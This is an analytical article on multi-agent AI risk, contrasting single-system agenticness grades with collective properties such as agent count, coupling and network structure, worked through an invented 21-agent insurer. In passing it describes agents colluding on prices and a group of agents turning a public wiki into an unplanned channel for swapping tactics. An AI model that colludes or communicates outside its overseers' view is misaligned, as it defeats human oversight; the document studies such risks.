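# Collective risk properties missing from single-system measures of agenticness

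## What agenticness frameworks and multi-agent risk taxonomies each record

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, usually over many steps, without a person directing each one. Researchers use the word *agenticness* for the degree to which a system pursues complex goals in complex settings, adaptably and with little supervision. A driverless car that carries a passenger across a city and deals with whatever happens on the way is more agentic than a chatbot that drafts a reply and stops. Several groups have split agenticness into graded dimensions, such as autonomy, so that a developer or regulator can describe a system by its grades.

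The frameworks in this line of work grade one system at a time. But agents also work in groups, and a group has properties that none of its members has. Two or more agents that interact form a *collective*, whether or not they act as one, and a *collective property* is one that a group has and that is undefined or trivial for a single agent. Six of these matter here:

- the number of agents
- the density and strength of the links between them (coupling density)
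- the pattern that the links make (network structure)
- how much the agents differ from one another (heterogeneity)
- who holds which information (information asymmetry, when the differences bear on a joint outcome)
- which agents or behaviours the surroundings cause to spread or die out (selection pressure)

A separate literature, on multi-agent risk, deals with properties of this kind, and it doesn't grade anything.

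### Grading one system

Much of the work on grading agenticness starts from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, lists its four dimensions as goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. These closely follow the wording of the paper's definition, under which a system is more agentic the more adaptably it can achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited supervision.

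*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) also uses four dimensions. Bent matches two of them to the OpenAI list, pairing "directness of impact" with independent execution and "long-term planning" with goal complexity. The planning match is close, but the other is looser because a system can act directly on the world with little independence if a person approves every step.

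Bent, a researcher at Duke University, adds an entry test. A system counts as an agent only if it has a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursues goals through multi-step planning, and keeps some record of the environment's state between interactions. A simple chatbot fails this test, and Bent rates the systems that pass as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time, through memory), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, is rated intermediate on temporal coherence because it stores maps and a cleaning history, but only threshold on goal-directed behaviour because it has only one goal.

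One of Bent's worked profiles covers a population. Park and colleagues (2023) placed agents driven by language models in a simulated town called Smallville, where the agents plan their days and talk to each other. Bent gives the Smallville agents a single shared profile and counts their ability to coordinate with other agents towards their level on environmental interaction. The profile therefore treats the town's social life as a skill of each resident, and it would be the same for a town of two. Bent recounts that Wooldridge and Jennings, in their 1995 account of what an agent is, listed the ability to interact with other agents alongside autonomy, perception and initiative, but none of Bent's five dimensions is devoted to that ability.

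The most finely graded of the frameworks comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each on a scale from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy scale from the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving vehicles. The *principal* in it is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In shortened form, three of the scales run like this:

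| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Performs no task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task, the rest under direct oversight | One goal, pursued directly | One task, with no transfer to related ones |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over at any time | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | A closely related set of tasks |
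| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Subgoals, each pursued fairly directly | Several domains that call on different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Many subgoals that need balancing and sequencing | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Generates its own goals without bound | All human cognitive tasks |

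Efficacy needs two judgements. One is how much the system can change its environment: constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The other is what kind of environment it acts in: simulated, mediated (people must act on its output before anything happens outside) or physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set these against each other in a matrix. If the three levels of impact count as *r* = 1, 2, 3 and the three environments as *c* = 1, 2, 3, every cell of the matrix fits a formula that they do not write down:

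$$E = r + c - 1$$

A system that can only observe gets E.0 in any environment. The formula reveals a strong assumption in the matrix, that one more step of power counts exactly as much as one step towards a more consequential environment. The paper calls such judgements heuristics and accepts that the weights may need adjusting.

Their profile of a Waymo self-driving car illustrates the scales. The car gets A.4 because it drives without human control but stays connected to remote staff for edge cases. It gets E.4, which means intermediate impact in the physical column (2 + 3 − 1), because it changes traffic flow in ways that nobody can simply reset, though only within transport. It gets GC.4 because getting a passenger safely to a destination breaks down into planning a route, avoiding obstacles and following traffic rules, and the car must constantly balance safety, speed and comfort. It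 gets G.2 because it performs only one group of related tasks, driving and navigation.

ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chat model from 2022, gets A.2, E.2, GC.3 and G.3. The car scores higher on three dimensions and lower on generality, so which is more agentic overall depends on how one weights the four. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore keep the grades separate in what they call an *agentic profile*.

The grades are less precise than their numbering suggests. A G.1 system can "master" one task, but Lassiter and Bent (2026) object in *Defining AI Agents* that the scale doesn't define mastery. They suggest using behavioural practitioners' criteria, which specify a percentage of accuracy and how often the learner must reach it. Profiles also go out of date, because adding tools or memory to the same underlying model, or releasing it in a service with millions of users, can change several grades at once.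 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want a new assessment for each deployment.

### A search for measures of groups

If this literature already contained a tested measure of a group, an assessor could add it to the profile. The survey by Lassiter and Bent is a good place to look for one. It collects metrics and benchmarks, with formulas, for each of Bent's five dimensions, and feeds a public website, the Agent Compendium.

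No measure in the survey scores a group. The closest in name is the Collaboration Quality Index, which averages the quality scores of an agent's collaborative tasks. In the survey's example, a clinician and an agent work through three diagnoses together, the sessions score 4, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the index is 4.33. This rates how well one agent works with a partner. Twenty agents would have twenty indices, which would not show who worked with whom.

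Elsewhere the survey draws on research about groups of agents but uses it only to assess individual ones. Four of its consistency measures come from Rath (2026), a paper on how the behaviour of multi-agent systems degrades over long interactions. They cover output similarity, the stability of problem-solving approaches, confidence calibration and the order of tool calls. Lassiter and Bent present them as signs that an agent has drifted from its own earlier behaviour. Their definition of resilience comes from a 2025 paper by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues on cooperative resilience in multi-agent systems, but the metrics under it are for single agents, such as the share of multi-step tasks in which "the agent" recovers from its own errors.

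Trajectory consistency, which the survey takes from Rabanser and colleagues (2026), could quite easily be adapted to compare different agents. It uses several runs of the same agent on the same task, and averages how much the mix of actions differs between each pair of runs. The same calculation, applied to one run from each of several agents, would give a rough score of how alike they are, but Lassiter and Bent don't use it that way.

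The survey sorts everything under five dimensions of a single agent, so a group measure such as network density would have had no heading to go under. The absence of group measures from the survey therefore doesn't prove that none exist, but it does show that someone who works through the agenticness literature as the survey organises it won't find one.

### The multi-agent taxonomy

The researchers who write about groups of agents are often the same people who write about single systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel both advised on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its second author, Alan Chan, led the 2023 paper on increasingly agentic systems. The gap between the two literatures therefore probably reflects a division of labour more than an oversight. The report classifies risks and separates *failure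 modes*, the ways in which a system goes wrong, from *risk factors*, the conditions that make failure more likely.

There are three failure modes, and what distinguishes them is what the agents want and what everyone else wants of them:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to act together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different but overlapping goals end up with an outcome that some alternative would have improved for at least one of them at no cost to the rest.
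- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they ought to compete, as in a market.

Better general capabilities should reduce miscoordination, since agents that communicate well can agree on a plan. Hammond and colleagues expect no such benefit for conflict or collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable.

A small experiment of theirs shows why testing each agent alone can miss this kind of failure. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. One learned US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian conventions, under which they move left. Pairs of models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. Each model was following its training, so a tester who had only one of them could have found no fault. The experiment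 shows fairly clearly that such failures are possible, but not how often real agents would clash, because the experimenters built in the conflict using training data that another model generated for the purpose.

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, however serious it is. This rules out the alignment of an individual system with its designers' intentions, which is the focus of most AI safety work. They do include risks that a single system can suffer but that become much harder to deal with, or different in kind, among many systems, such as small errors that compound as they pass along a network. A collective property, in the sense used here, must be undefined or trivial for one agent, which is a stricter condition. A risk in the taxonomy therefore needn't rest on a collective property, and an assessor can't treat the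 taxonomy as a list of such properties.

The seven risk factors, with the nearest of the six collective properties beside each, are these:

| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Nearest collective property |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict | Information asymmetry |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group | Network structure, coupling density, heterogeneity |
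| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of those who deploy agents, favour undesirable behaviour | Selection pressure |
| Destabilising dynamics | Systems that adapt to one another produce feedback loops and unpredictability | Coupling density, in part |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises and lose gains that both sides wanted | None |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into something with new goals or capabilities | None |
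| Multi-agent security | Groups open new routes for attack | None |

The collective properties match the risk factors unevenly. Two properties each have their own factor of the same name. Three others fall under network effects, which is an odd place for heterogeneity. Hammond and colleagues list "homogeneity and correlated failures" there as one of three instances. But a *correlated failure* is one that several agents have because of a shared cause, which need not spread through any link between them. For example, sixteen copies of a model that never exchange a message can all misread the same sentence.

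The number of agents has no row. The whole taxonomy presupposes multiple agents, and Hammond and colleagues discuss their number mainly in a footnote, where they observe that developers can copy software so cheaply that the cost of training one system spreads over millions of instances. Three factors have no match among the six properties. Commitment concerns what agents can promise, and security concerns what attackers can do. The third, emergent agency, occurs when a collective has goals or capabilities that no member has, and is better understood as a possible result of the six properties than as a seventh.

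The taxonomy presents its seven factors as neither necessarily exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so gaps and overlaps are not mistakes. Its case studies place the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within a single afternoon, under both network effects and destabilising dynamics. They place algorithmic price collusion among German petrol stations under selection pressures and emergent agency as well as collusion itself. An assessor who checks a system against the factors one by one can therefore count the same fact twice, and may leave out a fact that fits none of them. The factors also have no scale, so an assessor can record that network effects are present but has no level like A.3 or A.4 to show how strong they are.

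### An insurer with 21 agents

An invented example makes the difference concrete. No real company stands behind it.

An insurer runs 21 agents on one base language model, and the agents differ only in their instructions and permissions. One is a coordinator, 16 are claim handlers, and four are checkers. The coordinator is linked to every other agent. Each handler is also linked to one checker, and each checker serves four handlers.

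The coordinator sends an ordinary claim to a handler, which reads it, compares it with the customer's policy, asks for missing documents and proposes a payment. The payment goes out once the handler's checker approves it. When a claim is flagged because it looks fraudulent or unusually large, the coordinator sends it to all four checkers so that it gets four reviews instead of one. The insurer's staff hear about a claim only when a customer appeals.

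The coordinator has one more job. It bargains over prices with agents that belong to repair firms, and the insurer doesn't control those.

All three failure modes could occur here. The 21 agents have one principal and one job, and Hammond and colleagues think a single principal with several agents is perhaps the most likely setting for miscoordination. The bargaining involves different principals with partly opposed interests, so it can end in conflict. The repair firms' agents could collude to keep prices up. Under the scope rule, one handler misreading one policy is a single-system error, but it is a multi-agent risk if all sixteen handlers misread it the same way and the checkers then approve the result.

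Now take one handler and grade it on the four scales of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

**Goal complexity** is the easiest to rate. The handler is at GC.3, because settling a claim breaks into subgoals (confirm the cover, collect the documents, estimate the loss, propose a sum) and the handler pursues each of them fairly directly.

**Generality** is G.2, by the same reasoning used for the Waymo car. The underlying model could do much more, and might well be graded G.3 as a bare chatbot, but in this deployment it does one set of closely related tasks.

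**Efficacy** is harder to grade. Money reaches a customer's bank account with no person in between, so the environment isn't strictly mediated, but a bank transfer isn't a physical object either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can operate a computer and call other software, and gave it E.3. A handler has a narrower set of actions, but its payments are hard to reverse, so E.3 seems fair. If an employee had to release each payment, E.2 would be the better grade.

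The handler's **autonomy** grade depends on whether approval by another AI counts as external control. The handler does most of the work alone, but a checker, which is also an AI, must approve the critical step, the payment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that external control may in some cases come from another AI system, so under their wording the handler gets A.3. If only human control counted, it would get A.4, because staff are involved only on appeal. Under their wording, the grade would still be A.3 if the checker were an experienced claims adjuster.

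The handler's profile is A.3, E.3, GC.3, G.2. It describes a handler reasonably well, and the other fifteen handlers have the same profile. If the insurer replaced the four checkers with a different company's model, the handler's profile would stay the same, although a checker that doesn't share the handler's blind spots is much more useful. The profile also wouldn't change if every handler could consult every checker, or if handlers could message one another. It doesn't record that a handler sees only its own claims. If a ring of claimants sent one small fraud to each of the sixteen handlers, each handler would see what looked like a single small claim. The profile also doesn't record whether the insurer rewards speed or accuracy when it chooses which handler instructions to keep.

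Grading all 21 agents instead of one would capture only one more collective property, the number of agents. The list would have 21 rows of only three kinds, one each for the coordinator, the handlers and the checkers, and it would be the same if the agents had never exchanged a message. It would also leave out the repair firms' agents. The insurer has no access to them and so can't grade them, yet the prices it pays depend on them as much as on its own coordinator.

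## Deciding what the system is and counting its agents

An assessor examining the insurer has to decide whether to include the repair firms' agents, and then count the agents. Most measures of a group use the number of agents, so a mistake in either step affects the later results.

### Drawing the boundary

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) defines an agent system by four parts: a set of agents, the environment they share, the pattern of who can message whom, and the rules that direct the work. This is a good checklist, but it doesn't cover how to choose the set of agents, which is the hard part.

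One possible boundary, based on control, includes every agent that the insurer can change or switch off, for a total of 21. Another, based on interaction, includes every agent whose actions can affect the outcome being assessed, here the sums that the insurer pays. If nine repair firms each bargain through one agent, the interaction boundary includes 30 agents.

The control boundary shows what the insurer can fix. But conflict or collusion over repair prices can't be described within that boundary, so an assessor who cares about those failures also needs the list for the wider one.

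The wider boundary needs a stopping rule, because a repair firm's agent may bargain with the agents of parts suppliers, and so on. A workable rule is to include any agent that exchanges messages with the insurer's agents or writes to something they read, and to note what lies outside the boundary. The rule covers writing because agents can communicate through channels that nobody built for them. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, describe how a group of OpenAI agents turned a public German wiki into a message board in May and June 2026 and swapped tactics on it. A diagram of the intended system would probably not have included the wiki.

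### What makes an agent one agent

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, opens with an imagined Claude model that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. These could count as seventeen agents or as one. The paper proposes looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which could be fewer than the instances, but notes that such bundles are hard to isolate in practice. A developer can copy a model's weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or a whole conversation so far. After a conversation is copied, there may be no good reason to call either version the original.

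The insurer has this problem too. Suppose that on busy days each handler starts three copies of itself to search a customer's documents in parallel, and each copy shuts down after returning its findings. That adds 48 running programs, each of which may exist for a minute.

A repair firm may have bought a "negotiation agent" that is really a planner with several workers under one product name, and the insurer would see a single correspondent. *Position* (2025), a paper on the identity of language-model agents, points out that identifying an agent takes both a criterion and a means of checking whether a given system meets it. The insurer can choose any criterion for the firms' agents but has almost no means of checking whether they meet it, so its count is a lower bound.

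Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask a related question, "When does one agent become a different agent?", and leave it open. They have in mind changes over time that put a profile out of date. An assessor usually counts agents at a single moment, but the question also affects counts over a period. If the insurer replaces the model behind a handler halfway through the year, the assessor has to decide whether 16 or 17 handlers worked on claims that year. It seems sensible to say 16 if the new model takes over the old one's instructions and case notes. The handler's profile still needs redoing, so an event can change a profile without changing the count.

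### Three ways to count

**By running instance.** Each copy of a model running at a given moment counts as one agent. The insurer has 21 agents on a quiet day and 69 on a busy one.

One way to count agents is to include each component that keeps its own record of events and pursues its own assigned objective. The document searchers don't qualify, because they work for a handler and keep no record. Kim and colleagues use a similar criterion. They treat a model that criticises its own draft as a single agent, since everything happens in one loop, and they give every agent in a team its own memory.

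**By principal.** All the agents with the same principal count as one.

| Counting rule | Insurer's own agents | With nine repair firms |
|---|---|---|
| Running instances | 21 to 69 | At least 30 to 78 |
| Separate memory and goal | 21 | At least 30 |
| Principals | 1 | 10 |

Counting agents by memory and goal gives the most useful main figure, because agents that share both have little to miscoordinate about. But if the insurer gave all sixteen handlers a shared notebook and queue of claims, they would count as one agent and the total would fall from 21 to 6, even though they could still approve sixteen bad payments at once. The number of running instances captures that exposure, as well as the cost. The number of principals shows whether anyone in the system has a reason to bargain or cheat. An assessor can report all three counts in one line: 21 agents, up to 69 instances, one principal.

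### What grows with the number

Among *n* agents the number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 210 for 21 agents and 435 for 30. Tripling the agents multiplies the pairs by about nine, so a miscount gets worse at this step. An assessor who finds 69 instances where the plan listed 21 has 3.3 times as many agents to deal with, and 2,346 possible pairs, about eleven times as many. These are ceilings. Most of the insurer's 210 pairs never exchange a message, and finding out which do is a separate job.

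The number of possible subgroups grows much faster. A set of *n* agents has 2 to the power *n* subsets, counting the empty set and each agent alone, so 21 agents have 2,097,152. Testing every subset for collusion at one test a second would take about 24 days for 21 agents and about 34 years for 30. If the sixteen handlers are interchangeable, and the four checkers are too, only 170 different mixtures remain (2 × 17 × 5). But this count ignores which checker serves which handler, and it assumes that the copies behave alike, which the assessor would have to measure.

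### Whether more agents do better

Kim and colleagues, who work at Google and MIT, ran the largest controlled comparison of teams against single agents. It covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team design. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with scores from six sets of tasks, worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team:

- independent, where agents work separately and a final step joins up their outputs
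- centralised, where an orchestrator hands out the work and checks it
- decentralised, where all the agents debate with one another
- hybrid, which adds some messages between peers to an orchestrator

Prompts and tools were identical throughout, and a team had the same total computing budget as a single agent. Without that control, a team could do better simply by using more compute. Stanford researchers found that this largely explained teams' advantage, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*.

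The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a relative gain of 80.8%. That work divides well because one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news. In PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the game Minecraft where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored lower than a lone agent, from 39% lower for hybrid teams to 70% lower for independent ones. A lone agent crafting a wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and the team used its budget on messages. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, teams scored 0.3% below single agents.

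The number of agents had no detectable effect of its own in their statistical model (*p* = 0.487). This is a weak test, because that analysis covered only one to four agents. In a smaller experiment with up to nine, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. They also fitted a curve to the number of reasoning turns *T* that a team needs:

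$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

The curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with a measured 7.2 for one. But three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three decentralised ones took 26.1, so a team's design can matter as much as a few extra members. Extending the curve to the insurer's 21 agents would be guesswork. Kim told VentureBeat that the practical limit of three or four agents is "a current constraint, not a permanent ceiling".

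The study's most widely repeated figure is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, against 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised teams. These are trace-level factors, which estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, and Kim and colleagues derive them from the text that the agents generate. Actual failures rose far less. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, and Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 is also odd, because independent agents don't coordinate and the paper records no coordination failures for them. An assessor who wants to know how much more often a team will be wrong should use the task-level ratio.

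### When a larger group splits

Pavlova and Tanaka, of NTT Research and Harvard, studied a different effect of group size in an experiment where each agent sees only a small crop of a hidden national flag and the group has to work out the country by talking. In the main test of size, groups of 4 to 128 copies of GPT-4o talked in pairs, with one speaker and one listener at a time. The average share of agents with the right answer rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell.

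When small groups failed, they tended to agree on a false answer, which Pavlova and Tanaka define as at least 85% of agents naming the same wrong country. Large groups tended to split instead, with no answer reaching 85% and at least two holding 25% each. In one run with a French flag as the hidden flag, sixteen agents agreed on France, while sixty-four divided between France and Peru.

Their explanation starts from who holds decisive evidence. If a share *a* of crops clearly favours some answer, the chance that a group of *N* has nobody with such a crop is

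$$(1-a)^N$$

In one illustration, about 29% of crops point to the true country and 16% to a rival. A group of four has a 25% chance of containing no agent with good evidence for the truth, and a 50% chance of containing none with evidence for the rival. In a group of sixteen, those chances are 0.4% and 6%, and at sixty-four nearly every group has both kinds of agent. Neither kind changes its answer, and their messages keep persuading other agents to join each side. Explaining the fall in accuracy requires a further assumption about which way agents with unclear crops lean, so the theory explains the splitting better than it explains the peak in accuracy.

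Pavlova gave a more familiar explanation in an interview with Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, saying that people in a large group mostly talk to those who already agree with them. That explanation doesn't fit the paper's model well, because the model pairs speakers and listeners at random. In the model, the camps persist because of what agents have seen, without agents having to seek out others who agree with them.

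Sixteen is not a general limit. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying their observations to deployed groups of agents, and models newer than GPT-4o may behave differently. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) tested how strongly a model follows the majority as the group grows. For GPT-4o, this tendency weakened until, past a certain group size, consensus was no longer possible. For Claude Opus 4.8 it didn't weaken, apparently because that model can count its peers' opinions accurately however many there are.

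Other experiments found a different best size or none at all. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), going from three agents to five barely changed how well groups solved a logic puzzle. In *CollabSim* (2026), larger groups lost shared understanding in a trading game about making shapes. They gained it in an investment game, but only because everyone learned to expect the others to defect. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that size had non-linear effects that differed by model, though outcomes became easier to predict above a critical size.

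### Using the count, and noticing that it is wrong

From the insurer's count of 21 agents, an assessor can work out the maximum number of links and how many sets of logs to request, but not whether a twenty-second agent would help. The count also shouldn't be compared with Pavlova and Tanaka's sixteen, because their groups settled one question together and the insurer's 21 agents never do so as a group. The largest group that judges one claim together is the four checkers on a flagged case. In the flag experiment, groups of four were more prone to false agreement than to splitting, though the comparison is loose because each checker reads the whole claim.

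An undercount usually shows up in records the insurer already has. For example, the message log may contain a sender that isn't on the list, or the model provider's bill may show 69 simultaneous sessions when the plan has 21. A more direct check is to suspend one handler in a test copy of the system. If its claims are still processed, something not on the list is processing them.

An overcount is harder to spot, particularly among agents that the insurer doesn't control. Suppose the insurer offers one repair firm a special rate in confidence, and another firm's agent mentions the rate the next day. The two firms may be using one agent with a single memory, in which case the list of 30 is too long. Or they may be using two agents that are in contact with each other.

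## Mapping how the agents are connected

A count of 21 agents gives no hint of which agents can affect one another. Finding that out takes three measurements, which writers on multi-agent risk often run together:

- **Link density:** the share of all possible pairs of agents that have a link.
- **Coupling strength:** how much, and how fast, a change in one agent changes another.
- **Network structure:** the pattern that the links make, such as a chain, a hub with spokes, or a full mesh in which every agent has a link to every other.

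Link density and coupling strength together make up coupling density, but they can change independently. Two agents that exchange one message a year have the highest possible link density, 1, and almost no coupling. Hammond and colleagues expect networks to become both faster and denser as AI systems take over roles from people. Coupling strength rises because software passes on information and acts on it quickly, and link density rises because general-purpose agents can deal with almost any partner. Describing a network only as "highly connected" therefore doesn't show which of the two has changed.

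### Counting the insurer's links

With *L* links among *n* agents, link density is

$$D = \frac{2L}{n(n-1)}$$

The insurer's coordinator is linked to each of the 20 other agents, and each of the 16 handlers is also linked to its checker. That makes 36 links out of 210 possible pairs, a density of 0.17.

The links are unevenly spread. The coordinator has 20, each checker has 5 (to the coordinator and four handlers) and each handler has 2. These add up to 20 + 4 × 5 + 16 × 2 = 72, twice the 36 links, because each link has two ends. If the coordinator stopped working, the other twenty agents would split into four unconnected groups of five, each with a checker and its handlers.

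Density doesn't measure how many hand-offs a message needs to cross a network. A chain of 21 agents and a hub with 20 spokes each have 20 links, so both have a density of about 0.10. A message needs 20 hand-offs to get from one end of the chain to the other, but never more than two to reach any agent in the hub.

The boundary also affects density. If the assessor includes the nine repair firms' agents, each with a link to the coordinator, there are 45 links among 30 agents and the density drops to 0.10. It drops even though all the original links remain and the coordinator now has 29 links. Densities are therefore comparable only between systems of similar size with boundaries drawn by the same rule.

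### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

Safety researchers mostly take the idea of coupling from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, four failures combined there. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone.

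Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means there is little slack. The encyclopedia entry lists its signs: processing can't be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there are few spare supplies or substitutes. A dam has tight coupling and simple interactions, since the failure of one part is easy to understand but makes others fail. A university has loose coupling and complex interactions, because another teacher can cover for an absent one but its parts interact in many unexpected ways.

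Nothing on that list refers to the number of links, so Perrow's coupling is close to coupling strength as defined here. His concept of interactive complexity overlaps with network structure, since its signs include feedback loops and parts with shared connections. But it also covers how well operators understand the system, which a map of links doesn't show.

Some later definitions of tight coupling also include how many links each part has. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a tightly coupled system as one where each part is "tightly linked to many other parts". *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), mentions only that a process must finish within a certain period once it starts. *Book Review*, hosted by Ohio University, comes closest to the definition used here, with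 parts that have "prompt and major impacts on each other".

The insurer's coupling is loose by one sign and tight by another. A payment could wait a day without much harm, so coupling is loose in time if the insurer chooses to use the delay. But a handler can send an ordinary claim to only one checker, which makes the coupling tight. Letting any free checker take any claim would loosen the coupling but raise the number of links from 36 to 84. Link density and tightness in Perrow's sense can therefore move in opposite directions.

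Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that society shouldn't build the most dangerous ones. He argued that safety measures add complexity. Dulac and colleagues call his conclusion too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices. Engineers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for instance, divides the sky into sectors, limits the hand-offs between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The insurer could similarly hold large payments overnight.

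### Why "strong coupling" should not include similarity

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, lists "strong coupling" among the risks of interacting agents. The term describes agents that are "too close and too similar", so that harmful patterns spread faster. The study attributes this mainly to agents relying on and trusting one another, rather than reaching the same decision independently.

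That explanation is about links, so similarity doesn't belong in the definition of coupling. Cutting the links between handlers stops them from copying one handler's mistake, but it can't prevent a correlated failure that comes from their shared model. If the definition covered both links and similarity, an assessor who found "strong coupling" wouldn't know whether to cut links or change models. Similarity may well make an agent more likely to accept another's message, but a test of coupling strength will detect that effect anyway.

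Such a test is simple to run on a copy of the system. Plant an error in what agent *i* sends to agent *j*, and compare *j*'s mistakes with those it makes on correct messages:

$$s_{ij} = P(j \text{ errs} \mid i\text{'s message has the error}) - P(j \text{ errs} \mid i\text{'s message is correct})$$

Suppose a checker approves 20 of 50 claims that contain a planted mistake and wrongly rejects 2 of 50 correct ones. The strength of the link from handler to checker is then 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36. The assessor should also record how long the effect takes, since coupling strength includes speed. The insurer has only three kinds of link (coordinator to handler, coordinator to checker, handler to checker), so six tests cover both directions of each. For systems whose links don't fall into a few kinds, *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) mentions earlier work that estimated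 a whole matrix of the effects of agents on one another.

### When a fault persists

Epidemiologists have a formula that combines coupling strength with network structure. Suppose a false rule gets into one agent's notes, for example that storm cover includes garden fences. In each round of work, an agent with the rule passes it to each linked agent with probability β. It loses the rule, because somebody or something corrects it, with probability δ. While few agents have the rule, their chances of having it follow

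$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \big((1-\delta)I + \beta A\big)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

where **s** lists each agent's chance, *I* is the identity matrix, and *A* is a grid with a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 elsewhere. The spread grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βλ per round, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. That factor is above 1, and the fault persists, when

$$\frac{\beta}{\delta} > \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

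*An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) formally defines the epidemic threshold as the level below which an epidemic dies out exponentially and above which it persists and can break out across the network. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) credits the result to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues.

The eigenvalue λ can be estimated by giving every agent a score of 1, then repeatedly replacing each agent's score with the sum of the scores of the agents linked to it. In a network like the insurer's, the scores soon grow by a factor close to λ each time. Because all handlers share one position in the network and all checkers share another, three scores are enough: *c* for the coordinator, *k* for a checker and *h* for a handler.

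$$\lambda c = 4k + 16h, \qquad \lambda k = c + 4h, \qquad \lambda h = c + k$$

These reduce to λ² − 4λ − 8 = 0, so λ = 2 + 2√3, or about 5.46, and the threshold is 0.18. Without the coordinator, λ would be 2 and the threshold 0.5.

The same calculation for other arrangements of 21 agents gives:

| Arrangement | Links | Density | λ | Threshold 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20 | 0.10 | 1.98 | 0.51 |
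| Hub with 20 spokes | 20 | 0.10 | 4.47 | 0.22 |
| The insurer | 36 | 0.17 | 5.46 | 0.18 |
| The insurer, if any checker can take any claim | 84 | 0.40 | 9.85 | 0.10 |
| The insurer, if all handlers can message one another | 156 | 0.74 | 16.36 | 0.06 |
| Full mesh | 210 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.05 |

The chain and the hub have the same density, but a fault persists in the hub at less than half the spread rate it needs in the chain. Shared checkers nearly halve the insurer's threshold, although they looked like an improvement on Perrow's list. The nine repair firms' agents lower the density, but they raise λ to about 6.11 and lower the threshold to 0.16. A system with a smaller share of its possible links can therefore be easier to infect.

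With invented rates of β = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, which is above the insurer's threshold, and the false rule spreads by about 15% a round at first. It would die out in a chain with the same rates. To stop it, the insurer could raise the repair rate of all 21 agents from 0.4 to 0.55, or check only the coordinator, which it would have to correct in about 94% of rounds.

### What the threshold takes for granted

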